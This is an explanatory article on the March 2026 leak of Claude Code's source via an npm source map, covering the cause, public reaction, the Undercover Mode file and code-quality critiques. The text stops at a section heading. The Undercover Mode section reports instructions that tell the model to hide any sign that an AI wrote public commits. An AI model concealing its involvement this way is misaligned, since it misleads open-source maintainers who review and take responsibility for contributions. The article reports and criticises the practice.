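# Public and developer reaction to the Claude Code source leak

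## What leaked on 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, in a routine update. Scientific American counted roughly 512,000 lines. Programmers copied the code within hours. Over the following days they analyzed it, argued about what they found and wrote their own versions, while Anthropic sent takedown notices against the copies. An older story about a job interview at Anthropic resurfaced at the same time and started a separate argument about how the company treats supporters of open source (software whose code anyone may read and reuse).

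### The tool and its harness

Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's machine. The programmer Willison (2026) defines it as an agent that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a request to open a file, another program has to open the file and send back the contents. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

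The leak exposed the code of Claude Code's harness, the software around the AI model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that at least some of what Claude Code can do comes from the harness and not from the model. The harness also contains many of Anthropic's rules on what the model may do on a customer's computer.

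The leaked code was commercially valuable. VentureBeat (2026) put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year, and said business customers paid 80% of it.

The model runs on Anthropic's servers, but the harness has to run on the customer's machine, so Anthropic must give every customer a copy. One way it did so was through npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. Anyone could download the package, but few people could read it comfortably. Anthropic's programmers write in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with extra notation that helps to catch mistakes. Before a release, a program called a bundler merges their files, strips out the comments and shortens the names, often to one letter. The compressed ("minified") code runs just as well as the original.

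Anthropic kept a public repository (a store of a project's code and its history) for Claude Code on GitHub, but it did not contain the harness. bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) counts about 279 files in the repository, all scripts and settings, compared with more than 4,600 in the leak.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of the harness behind its own coding tool, Codex. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* suggests that a company that opens its harness is relying on its model and its speed for commercial advantage, while a company that keeps it closed considers the harness one of its most valuable assets. This is an outsider's inference from what Anthropic did, though a reasonable one.

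### How a debugging file exposed the code

Minified code is also hard for its own developers to debug. If the program crashes, the error report gives a position in the compressed file, which is of little use to a programmer. A source map is a debugging file that solves this by linking each position in the compressed code to the original file and line. *Inside Claude Code* compares it to a translation key. A source map lists the original files, and it can also include their full text in a field called "sourcesContent". Anyone who has a map with that field filled in can read the original source code.

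The build of Claude Code version 2.1.88 produced a source map next to the compressed program. npm publishes everything in the package folder unless a rule keeps it out, either a list of exclusions in .npmignore or a list of permitted files in the package's settings. No rule excluded the map, so the 59.8 MB file went to the public registry. Top Architecture Tech Stack reports in *What 510,000 Lines of Claude Code Reveal About Building AI Programming Assistants* that the package grew from a few megabytes to over thirty.

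By 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March, the security researcher Chaofan Shou had announced the find on X. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March. A late-evening release in California would fit both dates, since it was 1:23 a.m. there when Shou posted. Anthropic withdrew the version, and npm's public sequence now skips from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89, as PiunikaWeb (2026) noted.

Reports disagree about what the source map held. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* say it pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage, from which anyone could download the source. CodePawl (2026) and Alex Kim, an independent developer who publishes as alex000kim, looked at the package and wrote that the map itself contained the full readable source. CodePawl's *Claude Code source code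 leaked again via npm source map* adds that extracting the TypeScript took seconds. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* gives both accounts and credits the one about the zip archive to The Register.

The evidence for the map file is stronger than the evidence for the archive. According to the security vendor Penligent, people who put copies online said they had unpacked them from the map file in version 2.1.88, which would not require an archive. The file's size is also consistent with this, since half a million lines of source, plus the code of outside libraries, would account for much of its 59.8 MB.

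It is less clear who owned the zip. Penligent gives its location as a path on r2.dev, a domain that the hosting company Cloudflare lets customers use to make stored files public, so the address alone does not show who owned the archive. VentureBeat writes only that Shou's post linked to "a hosted archive". *Inside Claude Code* says Shou decoded the files and published them, in which case the archive could have been his own upload. If Axios and InfoQ are right that Anthropic owned it, the company made two mistakes, shipping a map in the package and leaving a storage bucket open. Penligent treats the exact path as unresolved, but the map was enough to expose the source either way.

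The published figures conflict less than they appear to. CodePawl's 57 MB and VentureBeat's 59.8 MB almost certainly describe the same file, the first in binary megabytes and the second in decimal. A third figure, 77 MB, matches neither. Most outlets give about 1,900 files, while bits-bytes-nn gives more than 4,600. Wukong Talks Architecture's *What the Claude Code Source Map Leak Reveals About AI Tool Security* reports that 1,884 of the 4,756 files in the map were Anthropic's own, which likely explains the difference. The rest were presumably third-party libraries that the bundler had merged in.

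Most of the copying happened on GitHub, and the size of the reaction is usually measured in GitHub stars and forks. A mirror is an unaltered copy of the leaked code that someone else has put online. A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account that stays linked to the original. A star is a user's bookmark on a repository. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before Anthropic's removals took effect. The Hacker News (2026), in a story last updated on 3 April, reported that one public copy had more than 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks. People can star or fork a repository without opening the code, so these figures don't show how many people studied it.

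### What the code contained

The files amounted to a complete working harness. InfoQ lists roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check, along with an engine that sends requests to the model and handles the replies, a system for running several agents in parallel, and a memory system. (InfoQ's figure of about 46,000 lines for the engine is probably a mistake, since CodePawl lists the engine's main file at 46 kilobytes.) The files also included Anthropic's instructions to the model, the programmers' comments, switches for unreleased features, and Undercover Mode, which tells the model not to reveal Anthropic's internal information in public repositories.

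The leak did not include the Claude model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The harness needs a model to work, so anyone with a copy of the leaked code still had to connect it to Anthropic's servers or to some other model. InfoQ reports that the leak did not affect the claude.ai web application. Anthropic said that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (passwords and access keys). That assurance does not cover internal data on model performance, which Axios lists among the leaked material.

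Some developers thought the leak was overblown. InfoQ quotes a commenter who argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because the prompts were in the program as plain text and the rest was available in minified form. The argument has some merit, since Axios notes that outsiders had already reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. CodePawl, who was not defending Anthropic, also wrote that source maps only make a previously painful task trivial.

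But the commenter goes too far in one respect, because the original files contained internal-only code that, as bits-bytes-nn explains, Anthropic's bundler removes from the version customers get. The leak therefore exposed parts of the program that no customer had received in any form. It also exposed original names, comments and structure, which InfoQ calls a qualitatively different level of exposure.

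### Human error or a bug

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. A spokesperson told several outlets that it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that the company was rolling out measures to prevent a repeat. This is right in the narrow sense that nobody broke in. AkitaOnRails, in *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), agreed that the statement was technically true but objected that the result was the same.

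Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote in posts on X that the deployment process had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". ITPro's *'There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated'* quotes him as saying that "it's never an individual's fault" and that the cause lies in "the process, the culture, or the infra". He added that the team had already improved the automation and had more changes on the way.

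Cherny's quoted remarks do not identify the step. Many articles name a missing exclusion rule as the cause. This is an inference by outsiders, though a good one, since a single line in .npmignore would have kept the source map out.

Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, was more critical, suggesting to Nolan that someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. Its denial is consistent with Cherny's account but doesn't reflect well on the company, because if someone could get a manual step wrong and the release still went out, there was no effective check on that step.

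A competing explanation was an open bug in Bun, the JavaScript runtime and bundler that Anthropic owns and uses to build Claude Code. Developers had found that Bun still produced and served source maps under production settings, which should turn them off (number 28001 in Bun's public bug list). NodeSource, which sells monitoring tools for JavaScript servers, argued that the leak came from this bug together with the missing exclusion rule.

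Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, rejected the theory. AkitaOnRails quotes his reply that the bug affects Bun's development server for web pages, while Claude Code is a terminal program whose build does not use that server. Cherny agreed. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports that Cherny confirmed the cause was developer error, not a tooling bug, and huizhou92 quotes him as writing that the leak was "not related to bun". Both men work for Anthropic, but blaming the bug would hardly have helped the company, since it also owns Bun. Sumner's technical point is specific enough to check and seems sound.

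Bun may still have played a smaller part. InfoQ and AkitaOnRails both write that Bun generates source maps by default unless a developer turns them off, which would explain why the file existed without any bug, but not why it went into the package. NodeSource concedes that responsibility sits with whoever owns the release process.

### The earlier exposures

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake before. According to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and Anthropic removed that version and took the public code down. This was too late to stop one user, who, according to CodePawl, recovered the source from a text editor's undo history.

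Reports differ on how many times Claude Code's source has leaked. Axios calls the March 2026 leak the second in just over a year, while InfoQ says it was reportedly the third. CodePawl has the fullest list, which includes another leak by the same route in about September 2025, but it gives no version number or other details for that one. Noqta names two 2025 versions that shipped with full source maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, and counts them as one earlier leak. Two leaks are well attested, but the evidence for a third is thin. Even two are awkward for the company, because the fix was one line and should have followed the first leak.

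The other exposure came to light on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft post about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had not yet announced. The draft described a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Opus, then the company's largest, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The other files included images, PDFs and details of an exclusive event for chief executives, according to a companion article in Fortune (2026). Anthropic closed public access after the magazine contacted it, and blamed "human error" in the configuration of its content management system, the software it uses to publish web pages.

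The two incidents had no technical connection. One involved a website's file store and the other an npm package. But they happened within a week of each other, and Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company in its industry, explained both with the same two words. Kim noticed people on Twitter starting to wonder whether somebody inside Anthropic was doing it on purpose. "Probably not," he wrote, "but it's a bad look either way."

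## The X post that linked to the code

The news spread from a single X post by Chaofan Shou (@Fried_rice). He wrote one sentence saying the source code had leaked "via a map file in their npm registry", and added a picture and a link to the code. Ludditus' *Dafuq* (2026), a blog post that collected reactions as they came in, reproduces the text. VentureBeat described Shou as an intern at Solayer Labs, which *Inside Claude Code* calls a blockchain startup. Other reports call him a security researcher, and he may well have been both.

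Shou's post went up at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time (8:23 UTC), as VentureBeat reported and the timestamp in the post's X ID confirms. *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026*, a long article by a software developer, gives the time as 4:23 UTC, which is four hours too early. It also puts Anthropic's withdrawal of the package at about 08:00 UTC, before Shou posted. That time is presumably also Eastern, mislabeled as UTC.

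Shou's link led straight to an archive of the extracted files, which anyone could open and which did not depend on npm. Without it, someone who had only heard about the source map would have needed to download the right version of the package, find the map and extract the files. A programmer could do that quickly, but only while npm still offered that version. One Hacker News commenter, whom Ludditus quotes, was a little shocked that the zip file was still available hours later.

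The package itself may also have stayed up for a while. According to *Claude Code's source code has been leaked via a map file*, an automated digest of the Hacker News discussion, commenters noticed that Anthropic had at first "deprecated" the version. Deprecating a version on npm adds a warning but leaves its files available. Removing them requires a separate command, "unpublish".

### What the view counts measure

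Contemporary reports give a rough series of view counts for the post, though few state the hour. PiunikaWeb wrote a couple of hours after Shou. Virtual Uncle's *Anthropic Accidentally Open-Sourced Claude Code This Morning*, a blog article, appeared the same day. Parameter gives no time for its figure, but its article already covers Anthropic's statement of 31 March. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the maker of a rival coding tool, refers to "yesterday's leak", which dates it to 1 April.

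| Views | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 31 March, about two hours after the post | PiunikaWeb |
| Nearly 10 million | 31 March, before Anthropic's statement | An early news report |
| 16 million | Unclear | *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* |
| 20.6 million | 31 March | Virtual Uncle |
| More than 30 million | 31 March or soon after | Parameter |
| Over 32 million | 1 April | Kilo |

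The 16 million figure is hard to date. The article that gives it also mentions three days of press coverage, and by then the count was about twice as high, so the figure probably comes from an earlier report. The other counts are consistent, and the post already had nearly two thirds of Kilo's total on the first day.

X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the home feed, in search results or on the author's profile. The user doesn't have to click or stop to read. Someone who sees the post on a laptop and again on a phone adds two views, and the author's own visits also count. The number of people who saw Shou's post is therefore smaller than its 20.6 million views, possibly much smaller. If each person saw it three times on average, it reached just under seven million people.

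The view count is an even weaker measure of downloads, because a view registers whether or not the user follows the link. Likes require a deliberate tap. When the post stood at 20.6 million views, Virtual Uncle recorded 34,000 likes, or about 0.17% of views. Comments were rarer still, with about 1,500 when the post had nearly 10 million views. Neither number measures downloads either, since people could take the code without liking the post, or like the post because they found it funny. But the gap between views and likes shows how much the apparent size of the reaction depends on the measure used.

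### From X to the forums and the press

The story quickly reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it received over 2,000 upvotes. Commenters there mostly discussed how the leak would hurt Anthropic. One thought the big loss was the product roadmap, which anyone could now work out from the switches for unreleased features. Others wanted to know whether they could legally have an AI study the code and build something similar. Some urged caution and suggested treating the files as tainted, while others asked what the moral problem was, given that AI companies had trained their models on billions of lines of other people's code.

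The biggest Reddit thread was in r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. Kilo counted more than 3,700 upvotes on the thread. These users have models whose weights anyone can download, and they wanted to know what they could learn from Anthropic's design about building a harness around one.

The more immediate concern on r/ClaudeAI was usage limits. Many users were paying customers who had complained for days, some for longer, that Claude Code was using up their allowance too fast. Anthropic had acknowledged that people were reaching their limits "way faster than expected" and said a fix was the team's top priority. One customer on an annual subscription estimated that they could use Claude on 12 days out of 30. Then a user announced that they had run OpenAI's Codex on the leaked source and that it had found and patched the cause of the problem. The post got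 more than 1,800 upvotes. The user openly said that they had done little of the work themselves and had tested the patch for only two hours.

An Anthropic developer, apparently Boris Cherny, replied in the thread. According to the summary that Ludditus reproduces, he confirmed the bug and promised a fix in the next release, but called the fix a "<1% win". If he was right, the bug could not explain customers' complaints. Two hours on one person's account is weak evidence against that estimate, though only Anthropic had usage data for all its customers. The episode is still the clearest case of outsiders getting something useful out of the leak within a day or so, since they found a real bug and the company agreed to fix it.

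Readers of Slashdot, an older technology news site, were less impressed. Martin relayed a list of the program's features in *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps*, and one reader went through it item by item, objecting that anyone who had used the tool already knew most of this. Much of the 65-comment thread was an argument about programming languages. Several readers could not see why Anthropic had chosen TypeScript, and proposed Python, Tcl or Erlang. Another reader complained that Slashdot had covered the leak after ignoring the problems with usage limits.

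On LessWrong, a forum where many regulars worry about the dangers of advanced AI, the first question was whether the leak was dangerous. *The Claude Code Source Leak* argued that it might embarrass Anthropic and weaken its competitive advantage but put no one at risk, because the dangerous part of Claude is the model's weights, which had not leaked. This holds for the catastrophic risks that LessWrong mostly discusses, but it leaves out customers who run the tool on their own computers. VentureBeat was already warning them that attackers could study the code too.

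General and business news outlets focused more on the company than the program. Nolan presented the leak as Anthropic's second lapse within days. Axios stressed the contrast with Anthropic's image as the safety-first AI lab and noted that the company was preparing to go public. It concluded that the leak would not sink Anthropic but gave every competitor "a free engineering education". The Wall Street Journal had covered the story by 1 April, and Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool* (2026) summarized the Journal's report under a subheading about cloning and security fears.

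Kilo cites a Yahoo Finance report that the leak had probably unsettled Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing at a valuation of $350 billion. The claim was made so soon after the leak that it could only be a guess.

### Jokes, indifference and calls to open the code

Much of the early reaction was amusement. The developer Wes Bos posted the full list of 187 verbs that Claude Code displays while it works, including "razzmatazzing", and Kilo recorded 374,900 views for the post. Many of the jokes were about a company that sells an AI programmer making a beginner's mistake when it published its own program. Santiago Valdarrama wrote on X that all was well in an age when AI writes everything and nobody reviews anything. People on Hacker News joked that Anthropic must have asked Claude to unpublish the package and that Claude had deprecated it instead.

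The jokes had some basis, since Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to the tool. But they probably don't explain the leak. By Cherny's account, the failure was in a manual step of the release, and more automation would have prevented it.

Others were unconcerned. "Nothing of real value has been disclosed," wrote a Slashdot commenter, who pointed out that competitors such as Codex were already open source and that Anthropic was the exception. This is a fair point about the general design, because coding tools resemble one another and their makers learn from each other anyway, but it is less fair about Anthropic's unreleased plans, which competitors could not have learned from Codex.

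The same comparison led others to say that Anthropic should now open the code officially. The most prominent was Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, who called the closed-source strategy "the biggest fumble in the AI era". He said bugs in the way Claude Code reuses earlier results were silently making some users consume 10 to 20 times more tokens, the units of text that count against a customer's allowance. He argued that outsiders would easily find and fix such bugs if the code were on GitHub. A Hacker News commenter wrote that Claude Code was obviously garbage and that opening it would at least get "a pair of human eyes" on it.

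Kilo agreed with Browne and went further, arguing that users should be able to read every line of a program that has access to their code and passwords. Kilo competes with Anthropic and has a commercial interest in saying so. It also distinguished a project that is open from the start, which outsiders review as it grows, from a closed one that gets all that scrutiny at once.

Some people on Hacker News objected that Google and OpenAI had only released toolkits for building agents, not the inner workings of their flagship products. That was at best partly true, because OpenAI publishes parts of Codex's harness. A better objection is that a company that chooses to open its code can first remove its plans, internal notes and anything else it wants to keep private. Anthropic didn't have that chance, so the leak is a poor test of how much opening Claude Code would have harmed it. The leak also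 didn't give anyone permission to use the code. Justin Schroeder, another developer, reminded people on X that being able to read source code doesn't make it open source, and that copying it still violated Anthropic's license.

The r/ClaudeAI thread gives Browne's argument some support, because outsiders found a real bug within a day or so of seeing the source. But if Cherny's estimate is right, the bug was small, and opening the code would have done little to fix what had made customers angry.

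### Whether the leak was a stunt

A few people suspected that Anthropic had leaked the code on purpose. *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* makes the case in detail without endorsing it, and concludes that human error is the most likely explanation.

The suspicion that the leak was a deliberate preview rests partly on its date. It came the day before April Fools' Day, and the code contained a virtual pet that Anthropic planned to tease to users from 1 to 7 April. But a program that will show something new on 1 April has to contain it by 31 March, so almost any leak that week would have exposed the pet. An April Fools' joke also has to be revealed as a joke, whereas Anthropic confirmed that the leak was a mistake and set about getting the copies removed.

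The article also offers a motive. About ten days earlier, Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, a popular coding tool from another developer, over its use of Claude, and many programmers were angry. The leak then showed them impressive engineering, and the article says their mood reversed completely within 48 hours, but it gives no evidence beyond its author's impression. Plenty of developers did admire what they found. But the same days also produced Browne's attack, the insults on Hacker News and a popular thread about a bug that was wasting customers' money, so the leak would have been a poor publicity campaign.

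The article also describes it as strange that Anthropic had left the Bun bug unfixed for 20 days. The delay would matter only if the bug had caused the leak, which both Cherny and Sumner deny.

Anthropic said the cause was human error, but it would have said the same if it had staged the leak. What it did afterwards is better evidence. Newser, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by Wednesday, 1 April, Anthropic had pushed for the removal of more than 8,000 copies from GitHub. The notices also hit legitimate copies of Anthropic's own public repository, which Cherny later called unintentional, according to PiunikaWeb. Anthropic probably wouldn't have gone that far if the removals were only for show. The article argues that Anthropic left at least one decentralized mirror alone and could have fought harder. But the mirror's operators promise never to take anything down, so removing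 that copy would have been hard whether or not the leak was staged.

The harm to Anthropic is also evidence against a publicity stunt. The leak gave competitors Anthropic's list of unreleased features while the company was preparing to sell shares. VentureBeat also found internal notes in the code that no marketing department would choose to publish, recording a false-claim rate of 29–30% for a newer version of one model, compared with 16.7% for an older version.

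The article also makes a weaker counter-argument. Hours before the leak, attackers had published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library unrelated to the news outlet, on npm. The article argues that nobody would time a stunt to coincide with this. But Anthropic could not have known about the attack when it made any such plans, so the overlap isn't evidence of its intentions.

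The February 2025 leak is stronger evidence against the publicity theory, because the tool was new then and Anthropic had no virtual pet to promote and no dispute with OpenCode to distract people from. Carelessness with releases explains both that leak and the later one.

The LessWrong post raised a different possibility, that somebody inside the company was leaking things against its wishes. An internal memo had leaked a few weeks earlier, during Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, and the post's author wondered whether the same person was behind both leaks. This is harder to rule out from outside, since Anthropic has not said who or what went wrong at the manual step. But the author had no evidence beyond the timing, and the two leaks are not much alike, because somebody has to pass on a memo, while a source map goes out with the release unless somebody stops it.

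## The dispute over Undercover Mode

Undercover Mode got more attention than anything else developers found in the code, according to Kilo. The file behind it is about 90 lines long and contains instructions for the model to keep Anthropic's internal information, and any sign that an AI did the work, out of its public contributions. Few people objected to keeping the internal information out.

### How the mode works

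Programmers save changes to a project in commits, each with a short message describing the change. To contribute to someone else's project, they propose their changes in a pull request, which has its own description, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. In a public project, anyone can read these messages, and they stay in the project's history. Claude Code can write them for the user. By default, it adds a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the Claude model to the commit message and a "Generated with Claude Code" footer to the pull request.

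*Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, by finisky, gives the fullest account of how the mode works. Claude Code checks which online repository the user's folder is linked to and compares the address with a built-in list of roughly twenty to thirty private Anthropic repositories. The mode is off only if the address is on the list, so it is on when the folder has no linked repository and while the check is still running. Anthropic could not exempt its whole GitHub account because the account also holds public repositories, such as the one for Claude Code.

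When the mode is on, the harness removes the co-author line and the footer regardless of the user's settings. It also removes the model's name and version from the system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model, and adds a list of things the model must never put in a commit message or pull request. These include internal codenames such as Capybara and Tengu, unreleased version numbers, the names of internal repositories and Slack channels, the phrase "Claude Code", and any mention that the writer is an AI.

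The instructions include examples of good and bad commit messages. "Fix race condition in file watcher initialization" is listed as good. The bad examples include a message about a bug found while testing Claude Capybara and an ordinary co-author line naming a public model. finisky thinks the bad examples almost certainly come from real incidents in which an employee accidentally revealed a codename. That may be right, but a careful programmer could also have made them up.

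An employee can force the mode on but not off. alex000kim quotes the comment in the file that gives the reason: "There is NO force-OFF. This guards against model codename leaks." finisky explains that if the mode is wrongly off, a codename can end up in a public history that other people have already copied, and Anthropic can't take it back, whereas a pull request just loses its credit line if the mode is wrongly on. InfoQ noted the irony of Anthropic leaking a system it had built to stop its AI from leaking internal details.

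The comparison makes sense for Anthropic, but it implies that a missing credit line is almost harmless, which the critics disputed. For a maintainer who wants to know whether an AI wrote a contribution, the omission itself is harmful.

### Whom it affected

Customers never had Undercover Mode. Every part of it depends on a value that Anthropic sets when it builds the program, and in the public version that value causes the bundler to delete the code. Both alex000kim and finisky read the file this way.

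Some press coverage made Undercover Mode seem more widely applicable than it was. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* described code that hides the tool's name when someone uses it in public repositories, but did not mention that this applied only to Anthropic's staff. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) suggested that the mode gave any organization a technical framework for using AI agents in public without disclosure. Organizations had little need for such a framework, because Claude Code's ordinary settings already let customers remove the co-author line and the footer. Several people pointed this out in a Hacker News discussion where d4rkp4ttern and others analyzed the code. Anthropic had since replaced the original on/off switch for these credits with a setting that also lets users write their own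 credit line.

The people affected were therefore Anthropic's employees and the maintainers who received their work. VentureBeat wrote that the file reveals "stealth" contributions to open-source projects, and finisky inferred that employees make such contributions routinely. Anthropic is unlikely to have written the mode if its staff never used Claude Code on public projects. But the file contains only instructions, so it can't show how many of these contributions there were or which projects accepted them. Some of the work would also have gone into Anthropic's own public repositories, which had no outside maintainers to mislead.

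### Hiding codenames or hiding the AI

Critics on Hacker News mostly pointed to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would", which they took to mean that Anthropic's AI was impersonating people. Kim made the same complaint more carefully. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that hiding codenames is reasonable, but "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

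According to Kilo, one defender wrote that the name "Undercover Mode" sounds spooky but that the file is largely about hiding internal information such as project names. Another called the whole affair a "nothingburger", arguing that customers have no unreleased model names or Slack channels to protect and that the instructions were plainly for internal use.

The critics' favorite line is weaker evidence than others in the file, because the sentence goes on to tell the model to describe only what the code change does, which is standard advice for any commit message. In the same thread as d4rkp4ttern, a commenter called mzajc quoted the ban on "any mention that you are an AI" and on "Co-Authored-By lines or any other attribution", neither of which is about codenames. The file also bans "Claude Code" and "Claude Opus 4.6", which were both public names.

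Anthropic also had a narrower way to protect its codenames. According to finisky, the code that writes the co-author line already substitutes a public model name when it doesn't recognize the model. That could credit the wrong model, but a line saying only "Co-Authored-By: Claude" would have been accurate without revealing a codename. A blanket ban is simpler, and a model may follow it more reliably than a rule with exceptions, so protecting codenames was probably still the purpose. But Anthropic explicitly banned mentioning AI, so it must have known that maintainers would not be told that AI was involved.

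Kim's phrase still goes a little too far. The instructions critics quoted tell the model to keep quiet about being an AI, but they don't tell it to claim to be a person. They also don't cover what it should do if a maintainer asks whether it is an AI, or stop the employee from adding a disclosure by hand.

*Inside Claude Code* raised another possibility, that the mode lets Anthropic test unannounced models in public without revealing them. One Hacker News commenter suspected that the company was using open-source reviewers as unpaid evaluators. The example about Claude Capybara suggests that employees used unreleased models while working on public code, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was studying how reviewers responded.

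Anthropic did not mention Undercover Mode in its statement to VentureBeat about the leak, and it did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

### Why maintainers want to know

The analyst firm RedMonk collected the AI policies of 70 open-source organizations in *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) and grouped their concerns into quality, copyright and ethics. All three came up in the argument over Undercover Mode.

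Quality matters because maintainers have limited time for review. One commenter in the d4rkp4ttern thread reviews AI code differently because it contains different kinds of mistakes. Another said that AI-written code can look well thought out when it isn't, and that some colleagues' work now needed a line-by-line check against the whole codebase. A third found the opposite, that AI makes a weak programmer's blind spots more obvious. These are personal experiences, but if the second commenter is right, a label is most useful when the code looks fine.

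An open-source license depends on somebody owning the copyright to the code. In March 2025 a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Some commenters concluded that nobody owns code written by Claude. Others correctly objected that the court had not decided whether the person using the AI could be the author. The US Copyright Office judges works made with AI case by case and considers prompts alone unlikely to be enough for authorship. Maintainers can't tell which code this uncertainty affects unless they know what an AI wrote.

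A commenter called mikkupikku compared hiding AI authorship to frying a veggie burger in bacon grease, arguing that you shouldn't trick vegans into eating meat even if you think they're wrong. The comparison works best for projects that have said they don't want AI code.

Many programmers thought the credit line was worthless. One compared it to the "Sent from my iPhone" advertisement at the bottom of an email, and another asked whether he should also credit his code editor. But an editor doesn't write the code, so it raises none of the copyright questions. The complaint about advertising is fairer, but it supports making the label plainer rather than omitting it.

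The maintainer Joey Hess, who posts as joeyh, reacted more strongly than most. In *banning all Anthropic employees*, he wrote that his policies required him to bar Anthropic's staff and contractors from all his projects, and asked whether anyone had a list of them. He argued that any project using the Developer Certificate of Origin should do the same. Contributors who sign the certificate declare that they have the right to submit their code under the project's license.

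Hess accused Anthropic of making tools that "explicitly lie" about where code comes from. That is an overstatement, because the certificate doesn't require contributors to name their tools, and leaving out a co-author line doesn't make the certificate false. His ban would also shut out employees who had written every line themselves. But his distrust was reasonable, because maintainers could no longer take a missing Claude credit as evidence that an Anthropic employee had worked without Claude.

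### What projects require

Some projects refuse AI-generated code altogether. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* lists NetBSD, Gentoo, QEMU, Zig and GIMP, and says such bans usually rest on licensing or the certificate of origin. Undercover Mode would make violations harder to spot.

Other projects accept AI help if a person takes responsibility for it. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted such a rule after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. A human author must vouch for each contribution, which must be worth the time spent reviewing it. Contributors must also say which AI tool they used and be able to answer questions about their work, as It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* reports.

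The Linux kernel has a similar policy, which shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may sign the certificate of origin, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Contributions should also carry an "Assisted-by" tag that names the AI tool and model version.

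An Anthropic employee using Undercover Mode could still take responsibility for a contribution, but would have to add the disclosure by hand. Even that would be a problem for a kernel contribution made with an unreleased model, because an accurate tag would reveal the model's name.

Kernel developers disagree about the tag. In July 2026 one patch, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, proposed deleting the requirement. Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model, the type of AI behind Claude), arguing that model names advertise AI companies for free and give reviewers little information. According to the message accompanying his patch, at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. The shorter tag would also suit a company that wants to keep its codenames secret, because it discloses AI use without identifying the model.

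## What developers said about the quality of the code

On 27 December 2025, Boris Cherny posted on X that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days and that Claude Code had written every line (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When the source leaked three months later, many developers therefore read it as a sample of what AI produces on a real product. Most verdicts were harsh and rested on a handful of findings shared on Hacker News and X.

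### The swearing detector

The finding that Hacker News discussed most, according to alex000kim, was a pattern that checks users' messages for swearing and other signs of frustration. It is a regular expression, or regex, a compact notation for searching text that programmers have used for decades. A shortened version looks like this:

`\b(wtf|ffs|this sucks|piss(ed|ing)? off)\b`

The vertical bars separate alternatives, so a message matches if it contains any of the phrases. The question mark makes the ending before it optional, which covers "piss off", "pissed off" and "pissing off". Each `\b` stands for the edge of a word. Without it, the pattern would find "ffs" inside "offset", a common word in programming. When a message matches, Claude Code marks it as negative in the usage data it sends to Anthropic, as the developer Rahat Chowdhury pointed out on X.

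People laughed that a company selling one of the world's best language models was using a regex with a list of swear words to judge its customers' mood. One Hacker News commenter compared it to a trucking company using horses to haul parts. Kim also enjoyed the irony but defended the choice. He told Scientific American that a regex costs practically nothing to run, whereas asking a model about every message would be expensive with so many users.

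The pattern is crude. It misses sarcasm and most complaints in other languages, and it counts users who only say that the old code they are replacing is horrible. Chowdhury and Kim both found that a match doesn't change Claude Code's answers, so these errors matter less. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Cherny, replying to Chowdhury, said the team puts the signal on a dashboard and calls it the "f***s" chart. The chart only has to show whether frustration rises after a release, and a crude count can do that if its errors stay roughly constant.

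Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, the angriest of the long critiques, concedes that a regex is faster and cheaper but treats its use as a sign of a culture in which "cheap beats correct". A more accurate method would probably have added little here. The better objection is about privacy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users expecting it.

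### A function of 3,167 lines

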